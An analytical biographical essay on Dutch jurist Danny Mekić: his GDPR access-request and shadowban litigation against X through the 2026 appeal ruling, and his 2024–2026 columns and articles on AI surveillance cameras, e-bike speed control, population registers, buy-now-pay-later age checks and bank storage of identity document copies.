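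Removal from search, which Mekić faced, is fairly easy to prove, as Leerssen explains, because anyone can type in the name and see whether the account comes up. Demotion, where a platform recommends a post to fewer people, is much harder to prove. If a post reaches 2,000 people when its author usually reaches 10,000, the platform may have demoted it, or fewer people may have found it interesting. Mekić would have had this difficulty too if X had not acknowledged keeping his posts out of non-followers' timelines. Leerssen concludes that users need help from regulators, auditors and researchers, who can examine a platform's data.

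### The access request

On 13 October 2023 Mekić also sent X an access request, which is a demand under Article 15 of the GDPR to see what data an organisation holds on a person and how it uses that data. He asked about the search ban, and two days later he added questions about recipients of his data, automated decisions, internal notes and blacklists. X replied a month later by referring him to parts of its privacy policy, and he went to court three days after that.

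On 4 July 2024 the court ruled that a general description of what X may do with people's data does not let a person check what X has done with their own. X had to give Mekić a full and faithful copy of his data, with enough context to understand it, and name the parties it had shared the data with. X suggested that he might want to write articles about its systems. The judge did not consider that an abuse, because people do not have to give a reason for an access request.

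Article 22 covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone subject to such a decision can also demand useful information about its logic and expected consequences. X argued that people had set the filter's parameters. The judge said the test was whether a person took part in the decision about this account, and nobody had until the later review.

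The judge found the effects significant because Mekić used the account for his work, and because a report to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, could lead to a criminal complaint and even bar him from the United States. The second reason is weak because Mekić only suspected such a report, based on a post by Elon Musk saying that X sends them automatically. X denied having sent one, and the judge found no evidence that it had. The effects might therefore not count as significant for someone who posts for fun and disappears from search for five days.

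The judge rejected Mekić's requests for information about NCMEC and blacklists, since he could not show that any such data about him existed. X denied using reputation scores and labels, but Mekić produced images of labels on accounts, and the judge ordered X to disclose his. X also had to disclose his entries in Guano, an internal system that records every action taken on an account in chronological order. X cited trade secrets, but the judge found that it had hardly explained them. Mekić had not asked for the detection algorithm, and the judge noted that he had no right to it.

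X had one month from formal delivery of the ruling to comply, after which it would owe him €4,000 for each day it had not done so. The judge imposed the penalty because X had not shown that it took its duties under the GDPR seriously.

### The penalty and the award

Mekić had the order served on 14 August 2024. X supplied some information that month on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused to sign. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalty, arguing that it had done everything it could.

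In March 2025 the court ruled that X was able to comply and had chosen not to. It rejected Mekić's request to raise the penalty because he had told X that he would not collect the money for the time being. At €4,000 a day, a year of refusal would cost about €1.5 million, a small sum for a company of X's size to pay to keep its records closed, and X pays nothing while Mekić does not collect. Universiteit Leiden reported at the time that X did not want to set a precedent. Mekić accused the company of being dishonest with its other users about their rights.

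In February 2025 Mekić received the Felipe Rodriquez Award from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, together with the former MEP Marietje Schaake. In Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić wins Felipe Rodriquez Award for successfully suing X*, he calls it "bittersweet" to be a champion for exercising a fundamental right, which he thinks should be much more normal. He says that platforms prefer users not to know about restrictions, because users who know can complain or sue. Even Mekić, a jurist who could argue his own cases, was still waiting for most of his data sixteen months after requesting it.

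In March 2025 the Authority for Consumers and Markets, which supervises compliance with the DSA in the Netherlands, refused Mekić's request to take action against X. Two members of parliament later said that his pending lawsuit was part of the reason. The government replied that the regulator sets its own priorities and may take such a lawsuit into account. A user who sues may therefore lose the help of a regulator whose action could also benefit other users.

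### The appeal ruling of April 2026

X also appealed against the order itself. By then it had released Mekić's Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and he had received about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, three researchers at the University of Amsterdam, wrote an unpaid expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (2025). They argued that X's assessments of Mekić and his posts are his personal data, even though he did not supply them. They thought the assessments were unlikely to be trade secrets, because they record the results of moderation without directly revealing its logic and so would be of little use to someone trying to reconstruct X's rules. They also considered the risk limited if other users made the same request. X's position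 is strongest on this last point, because thousands of users who pooled their labels might work out what triggers them, even if one person's labels reveal little.

On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled against X. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and examined X's objections section by section. The GDPR allows a company to withhold data to protect the rights of others, including trade secrets, but not to refuse all information. The judges therefore wanted to know what harm each disclosure would do.

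X gave no convincing reason to withhold most of the notes. Some labels marked content as unsuitable for work, and X could not explain how showing them to Mekić would help anyone evade its systems. Labels from the advertising system reflected only a level of reliability and did not reveal the system's logic. The spam filter had produced only a few labels, some of them out of date. The account security data contained little that Mekić did not already know, and X spoke only in general terms about the technical data. X must disclose all of this, and the penalty of €4,000 a day remains in force.

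X may withhold the names of its employees, which Mekić did not want, and the exact times of automated actions. The judges accepted that exact times would show how fast X's systems respond, which bot operators could exploit, so X need only give the day. They took the risk of evasion seriously where X could explain how it would arise. They weighed the harm of showing these notes to one user, so their approach does not fully address the worry about pooled records. A platform with evidence of pooling could still raise it in another case.

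Members of parliament called the ruling historic. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), saw it as an application of existing law to one set of facts, though she accepted that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She wrote on 3 June that X must comply immediately, and that if X did not, it was up to Mekić to enforce the ruling through the civil courts. It is unclear whether X has since handed over the notes or appealed to the Supreme Court.

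## Columns and research on AI surveillance and stored personal data, 2024 to 2026

While his cases against X were pending, Mekić also wrote about the data that shops, cities, banks and governments collect on nearly everybody. In early 2024 he published a series of newspaper columns and an article in a privacy law journal. He often argues in them that an organisation is using surveillance to address a problem it helped cause, and that a less intrusive remedy exists.

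### AI cameras in supermarkets

In his first column for *de Volkskrant*, on 7 January 2024, Mekić cites researchers at the University of Leicester who found that self-scanning checkouts give customers excuses for not paying. They can blame a barcode that won't scan, or see the unpaid item as wages for doing the cashier's work. Mekić writes that one in three loyal customers becomes a petty thief. He does not explain the method behind this figure, and an unscanned item may be an honest mistake.

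Mekić argues that supermarkets keep installing self-scanning machines because they save more in wages than they lose to theft. For example, if self-scanning saves a shop €40 an hour in wages and adds €15 an hour in theft, the shop gains €25. Cameras that cost €5 an hour and prevent two-thirds of the extra theft would add another €5. Bringing back the cashiers would save at most €15 in theft and cost €40 in wages, so a shop that considers only profit will buy the cameras.

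Mekić objects that such a calculation leaves out the cost to taxpayers of having the police deal with the thefts, and the customers who must empty their bags because an algorithm flagged them for walking too slowly. He would prefer staffed tills, which discourage theft without AI surveillance.

Mekić quotes Eelco Hos for the retailers' side, a retail expert who wants cameras that "flawlessly" track what each customer takes out of the shop. By Mekić's own account, shoplifting had reached a record level. Honest customers help pay for it through higher prices, as they would for more cashiers. Accurate cameras could also spare them the bag checks that Mekić dislikes. He gives no figures for how much of the rise in theft came from self-scanning, and a cashier cannot see what someone has hidden in a coat. Staffed tills are therefore a good way to reduce theft at the self-checkout, but perhaps only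 a small part of the solution to shoplifting as a whole.

How intrusive the cameras are depends on what they recognise. Under the GDPR, a shop that uses face data to recognise customers generally needs their explicit consent, and Dutch law makes only a narrow exception for security. The AI Act adds little for supermarkets so far. Its ban on live facial recognition in public places applies to law enforcement, with exceptions, but not to shops acting for themselves. The Act classifies systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk, but the duties for such systems did not yet apply in December 2026. Neither rule covers a camera that only compares the products in a bag with the receipt. Mekić does not mention the Act in the column, and no title on Leiden University's list of his publications refers to it, so his position on it cannot be inferred from either source.

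On 22 January he argued more generally, according to Leiden University's summary, that digital technology can feed distrust among people and between people and institutions, leading to worse cooperation, antisocial behaviour and conflict. In 2013 he had worried that people would stop trusting technology, but now he worried that it would make them stop trusting each other. The supermarket is a good example, since customers may feel less guilty about stealing from a shop that treats them as suspects. But controls can also create trust, as when people buy second-hand goods from strangers online because the website holds the payment until the parcel arrives. Mekić's argument is strongest against controls that don't benefit the person being checked.

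### Slowing bicycles from a distance

Amsterdam was spending public money on technology to slow electric bicycles to 15 kilometres per hour near places like schools, parks and busy junctions. Melanie van der Horst, the alderman for transport, called it "a welcome tool" for making the city safer. In *Amsterdam municipal plan for total control over private vehicles* (*NRC*, 20 March 2024), Mekić replied that a free society should not let the government control people's vehicles remotely. He feared that a city with this power would later want to decide where people may go, by which route and how often.

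The physical case for the plan is simple. A moving bicycle's energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has almost three times as much at 25 kilometres per hour as at 15. A child who steps out in front of it is much better off if it is going slowly. The alderman's statistics are less persuasive. Half of Amsterdam's traffic casualties in 2022 were cyclists, and one in ten of those cyclists rode an electric bike, so e-bike riders made up about 5% of all casualties. However, that figure leaves out the pedestrians and ordinary cyclists hit by e-bikes, whom the plan would also protect.

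Mekić blames the city for adding homes where there is no room and for discouraging cars, which pushes people onto crowded cycle paths. He also blames the national authorities for admitting ever faster and wider bicycles. He agrees there are good arguments for limiting them to about 16 kilometres per hour, but he would do it by keeping the fast models off city streets.

In one respect, a ban would restrict people more than the plan Mekić opposes. Someone with bad knees could lose an electric bike altogether, while the city would only slow it down near a school. Mekić could answer that a ban is public, applies equally to everyone and leaves no control system that a later government could use for something else. That is a good reason to prefer a ban, but "total control" is an odd name for a lower speed in certain places. The city could also avoid tracking anyone by having a transmitter at the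 school broadcast the limit, so that bicycles slow down without reporting their location.

He also predicts that the plan would fail, because teenagers who tune their bikes to 60 kilometres per hour would switch off the limiter. The worst offenders probably would, but they would evade a ban too, although inspectors can check shops and importers more easily than riders. Slowing everyone else would still make some accidents less serious.

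His complaint about the order of events is more convincing. When van der Horst said she was "not at all at the point yet" to judge whether the technology was good or bad, the city was already paying for its development, and paying for a system gives a city a reason to use it.

### The wartime register

*'Nie wieder' also means*, Mekić's last column as guest columnist, takes its title from the German for "never again". Mekić recounts how members of the Dutch resistance, dressed as policemen, set fire to Amsterdam's population register on 27 March 1943. The register contained details of 70,000 Jews, and the German occupiers wanted to use it. The fire brigade deliberately worked slowly. Mekić concludes that a society should not build registers that would be disastrous in the wrong hands, however good its present government is. He adds that people who say they have nothing to hide assume that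 nobody will change the rules.

He then lists what the Netherlands has been collecting: camera images, number plates, Wi-Fi signals from phones, public transport journeys and flight records. He adds face scans and fingerprints for people travelling to the EU, which he expected to begin in October 2024. That system started a year later and covers travellers from outside the EU. He also lists the European Commission's plan to scan private messages.

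The Amsterdam register was an ordinary one. A modern state could hardly pay pensions or run elections without something similar, and an occupier could also compile new lists. But Mekić asks governments only to shrink databases to a size that is "manageable and meaningful", which is less than his title suggests. For example, a parking enforcement car that photographs number plates can compare each one with a list of paid parking and delete the match within seconds, which leaves nothing to seize. If the city keeps every plate with a time and place for years, a later government can look up which cars stood near a synagogue on Saturdays.

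Mekić also argues that all this surveillance does little for safety, but his evidence is thin. He cites Geoffrey Stone, an American law professor, for the claim that data collected by the US secret services never prevented an attack. Stone sat on a panel that President Obama appointed in 2013, and its finding concerned the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The panel also found that another programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, had helped prevent attacks. Criminologists who pooled studies of security cameras found a modest fall in crime, mainly in car parks. Mekić wants more police officers instead of cameras and more municipal wardens instead of scanning cars. Wardens can also be biased or miss things, and he does not say what the additional officers and wardens would cost.

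In a March 2024 column on his website, Danny Mekić argued against abolishing the civil defence sirens, which warn the public without recording anyone. He put the saving at €0.75 per resident.

### Age checks for buying on credit

Online shops often let customers pay after delivery, through companies such as Klarna. Providers asked customers for a date of birth, but minors entered a false one, so two political parties, the VVD and ChristenUnie, proposed requiring customers to identify themselves. In *Debt problems caused by ‘buy now, pay later’* (*Trouw*, 21 March 2024), Mekić opposed this requirement. He did not argue against checking whether customers can afford the debt.

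Mekić expected minors to borrow an adult's identity. A 17-year-old had recently gambled away half a million euros of his grandfather's money using a copy of his father's passport. Millions of adults would also hand over more personal data, in the same month that thousands of stolen passport copies turned up for sale. Mekić thought the real problem was a business model that tempts people of all ages to buy too much and then profits when they pay late.

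The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, takes the opposite view of age checks. Its *Buy Now, Pay Later Market Update 2025* (2025) reports that almost 600,000 payments to buy-now-pay-later companies in 2023 came from minors' bank accounts, mostly those of children aged 13 to 17. In a survey of nearly 1,600 secondary school pupils, 13% used deferred payment, and more than half of them did not know that the minimum age was 18. Most of these children evidently used their own accounts, so a basic check would stop many of them, even if a determined child could still get through with a parent's passport.

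Such a check can be done without a copy of a passport. AFM mentions iDIN, a service through which a customer's bank confirms details to a shop. The customer still discloses some information, but the shop has no image of a document that thieves could steal. Mekić's objection is strong against collecting passport copies but much weaker against confirming a customer's age.

He was right that the problem is not limited to minors. The AFM counted about 310,000 users whose debts went to a collection agency in 2024. Some 66,000 of them were under 25, so almost four in five were 25 or older, and an age check would not have helped them. Collection often costs the customer €40, and more than a third of these debts came from purchases of less than €50.

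The evidence on the business model is mixed. Mekić cites an AFM estimate that collection accounted for 20 to 40% of the companies' turnover, but this figure doesn't measure profit. AFM reports that a Dutch court later asked several providers to show that late fees were not part of their revenue model. Three did so, partly with accounting documents, but a fourth supplied none.

AFM wants providers to assess whether a customer can afford each loan, however small, and to consult the national credit register. This addresses the cause of problem debt, but it requires data on income, spending and existing debts, which reveals more than a date of birth. Lower caps on late fees, which AFM also favours for small purchases, would fit Mekić's approach better because they require no data about the customer, but they would not stop anyone from borrowing too much. EU law requires stricter credit rules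 for these providers from 20 November 2026, and the Dutch bill to implement them also makes age verification compulsory.

### Must a bank keep a copy of a passport?

Mekić's most detailed work from this period concerns the Wwft, the Dutch law against money laundering and terrorist financing. The law applies to banks and many other businesses, including notaries, estate agents and casinos. In *Het opslaan van kopieën van legitimatiebewijzen, foto’s en video’s van cliënten*, Mekić (2024) examines to what extent these businesses may store copies of identity documents, photos and videos. He notes that about one in a hundred residents aged 15 or over fell victim to identity fraud in 2022, and that in reported cases fraudsters most often used copies of identity documents.

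The law imposes two separate duties. The business must first verify who the client is, more thoroughly where the risk of money laundering is higher, and then keep a record. The record can be a list with the client's name, date of birth and address, and the identity document's type, number, and date and place of issue. Since 2008 the law has also allowed the business to keep a copy of the document instead. Mekić explains that this was efficient when computers could not easily read text from an image.

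According to Mekić, regulators' guidance on the copy has since ranged from "not required" to compulsory for every client. The Dutch data protection authority used to say on its website that financial companies "may" make a copy, but in mid-2023 it changed the text to say that they must. The European Banking Authority's guidelines go further and call for video and audio recordings to be stored when software verifies a client without human help.

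Storing such material interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection, so Mekić tests it against two conditions that European human rights law sets for interference. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it requires, and there must be no less intrusive measure that would work. The regulators' contradictory guidance counts heavily against compulsory copies on the first condition, because clients can hardly foresee what the law requires. The written list counts against them on the second, because it is less intrusive. A bank can reply that a list shows only what an employee typed, whereas a copy lets a supervisor check years later whether the employee should have noticed a forgery. This is a real advantage, but it is greater for risky clients than for holders of ordinary savings accounts.

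The rulings so far have mostly favoured the banks. In *Uitspraak 2023 0004* (2023), the appeals committee of Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, sided with ABN AMRO against a customer who had edited the image of her identity document.

A similar dispute reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on 30 April 2024. *Wwft en de Avg* (Mekić, 2024) contains the ruling and a case note. A businessman had held a credit card from International Card Services (ICS), a subsidiary of ABN AMRO, since 2015. In 2021 ICS told him to photograph his identity document and his face with an app. ICS would keep both pictures while he was a customer and for seven years afterwards, two years longer than the Wwft prescribes. He was willing to show his document in person but wanted ICS to store a copy he had marked himself, so that thieves could not reuse it. ICS offered to send someone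 to his home or to let him go to a notary, and he refused both.

The court held that ICS had to keep a copy of the document it had checked. ICS could also insist on making the copy itself during the scan, because having an employee compare the customer's version with the original leaves room for mistakes. ICS adds its own watermark, and the court said that the customer could verify this through an access request. The Dutch data protection authority had meanwhile fined ICS €150,000 for not carrying out a required privacy risk assessment (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2023). The court held that this did not make the identification procedure unlawful towards the customer.

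The court took a practical view of how a company with many customers can work without errors, but it was lenient on necessity. It reasoned that ICS's method could be necessary even if ICS could have arranged matters differently. Under Mekić's second condition, a method is unnecessary if a workable and less intrusive alternative exists. However, the court found that the customer had not properly disputed ICS's evidence that its scanner detects forgeries better than trained staff, which weakened his case.

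Mekić also wrote a case note on a Kifid ruling of 19 July 2024 about a selfie video that LeasePlan Bank used to verify identity. Unlike a posted copy of a passport, a video can show that a living person matches the passport photo. But people cannot replace their face as they can a stolen passport, so the case for deleting the recording is even stronger than for deleting a copy of a document. Privacy First (2024), a Dutch campaign group, discusses Mekić's article and argues that the Wwft provides no legal basis for storing copies, selfies or videos for long. Kifid has continued to side with the banks on documents, holding in *Uitspraak 2025 0250* (2025) that a bank could require an unedited copy.

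The Dutch Supreme Court has since been more cautious. Its Advocate General advised that businesses must keep a copy, according to the law firm Houthoff's commentary *Boete wegens overtreding van art. 8 Wwft* (2026), but the court did not follow that advice. It found that the provision can be read in several ways and that the answer depends on the underlying EU directive, so a preliminary ruling is needed. This supports Mekić's complaint that the law is unclear, but it does not establish that the copies are unlawful, and businesses may still be obliged to keep them.

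### AI, human skills and large technology companies

Danny Mekić's website advertises a talk in which he warns that people lose skills as they rely on AI, which worsens the human contribution to AI and therefore its output. According to Leiden University, he had already argued in his second *Volkskrant* column that children need reading, writing and arithmetic before they can acquire good digital skills.

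The first half of the warning is plausible, since people get worse at things they stop practising. The second half depends on what he means by the human contribution. If he means the text AI systems learn from, developers can select better text, keep using older text, or train on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI systems have improved quickly while their use has spread, so any such decline has not held back progress overall. If he means the questions and judgement of the people who use AI, he has a better case. Someone who cannot write a sound contract will give worse instructions for one and miss the errors in the result.

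When Mekić discusses large companies, he mostly complains that authorities act too late. On the Dutch consumer programme *Kassa*, he discussed an American jury's finding that Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, was a monopoly. The Dutch competition authority had seen no reason to investigate. The verdict does not prove that the Dutch authority was wrong, because the jury applied American law to American evidence. In the same broadcast, he discussed the millions of cars that could fail their inspection because equipment in them depends on the 2G telephone network, which operators are closing down. This example supports his complaint better, because lawmakers could have foreseen that cars outlast mobile networks.

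Leiden University's page on Mekić also lists a news item about Instagram "accidentally" blocking search terms related to the US Democrats. Meta, Instagram's owner, called the blocking an error. As with X's word filter, outsiders could see that results were missing but could not check the company's explanation.

Mekić's interest in control over data goes back much further. *The war against privacy*, published on his website in 2013, describes Europe's dependence on American platforms that are subject to American law, which gives foreigners little privacy. It also sets out his idea of a personal cloud for every household, in which modems would contain a protected hard drive and people would store encrypted parts of their data on their friends' drives. In *A private cloud for every citizen*, also from 2013, Mekić wanted citizens to decide which companies could see their data, and called for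 stricter rules on governments first.

A thief or an occupier would then have to break into millions of homes instead of one data centre. But many households would not keep such a device secure, and a company that had once received the data could copy it. Mekić's website now advertises a talk on "data sovereignty battles" between world powers, which differs from the control he wanted for citizens. A government could gain independence from Washington by moving every citizen's records from American to European servers, but it would still have the kind of database he warned against in "Nie wieder".
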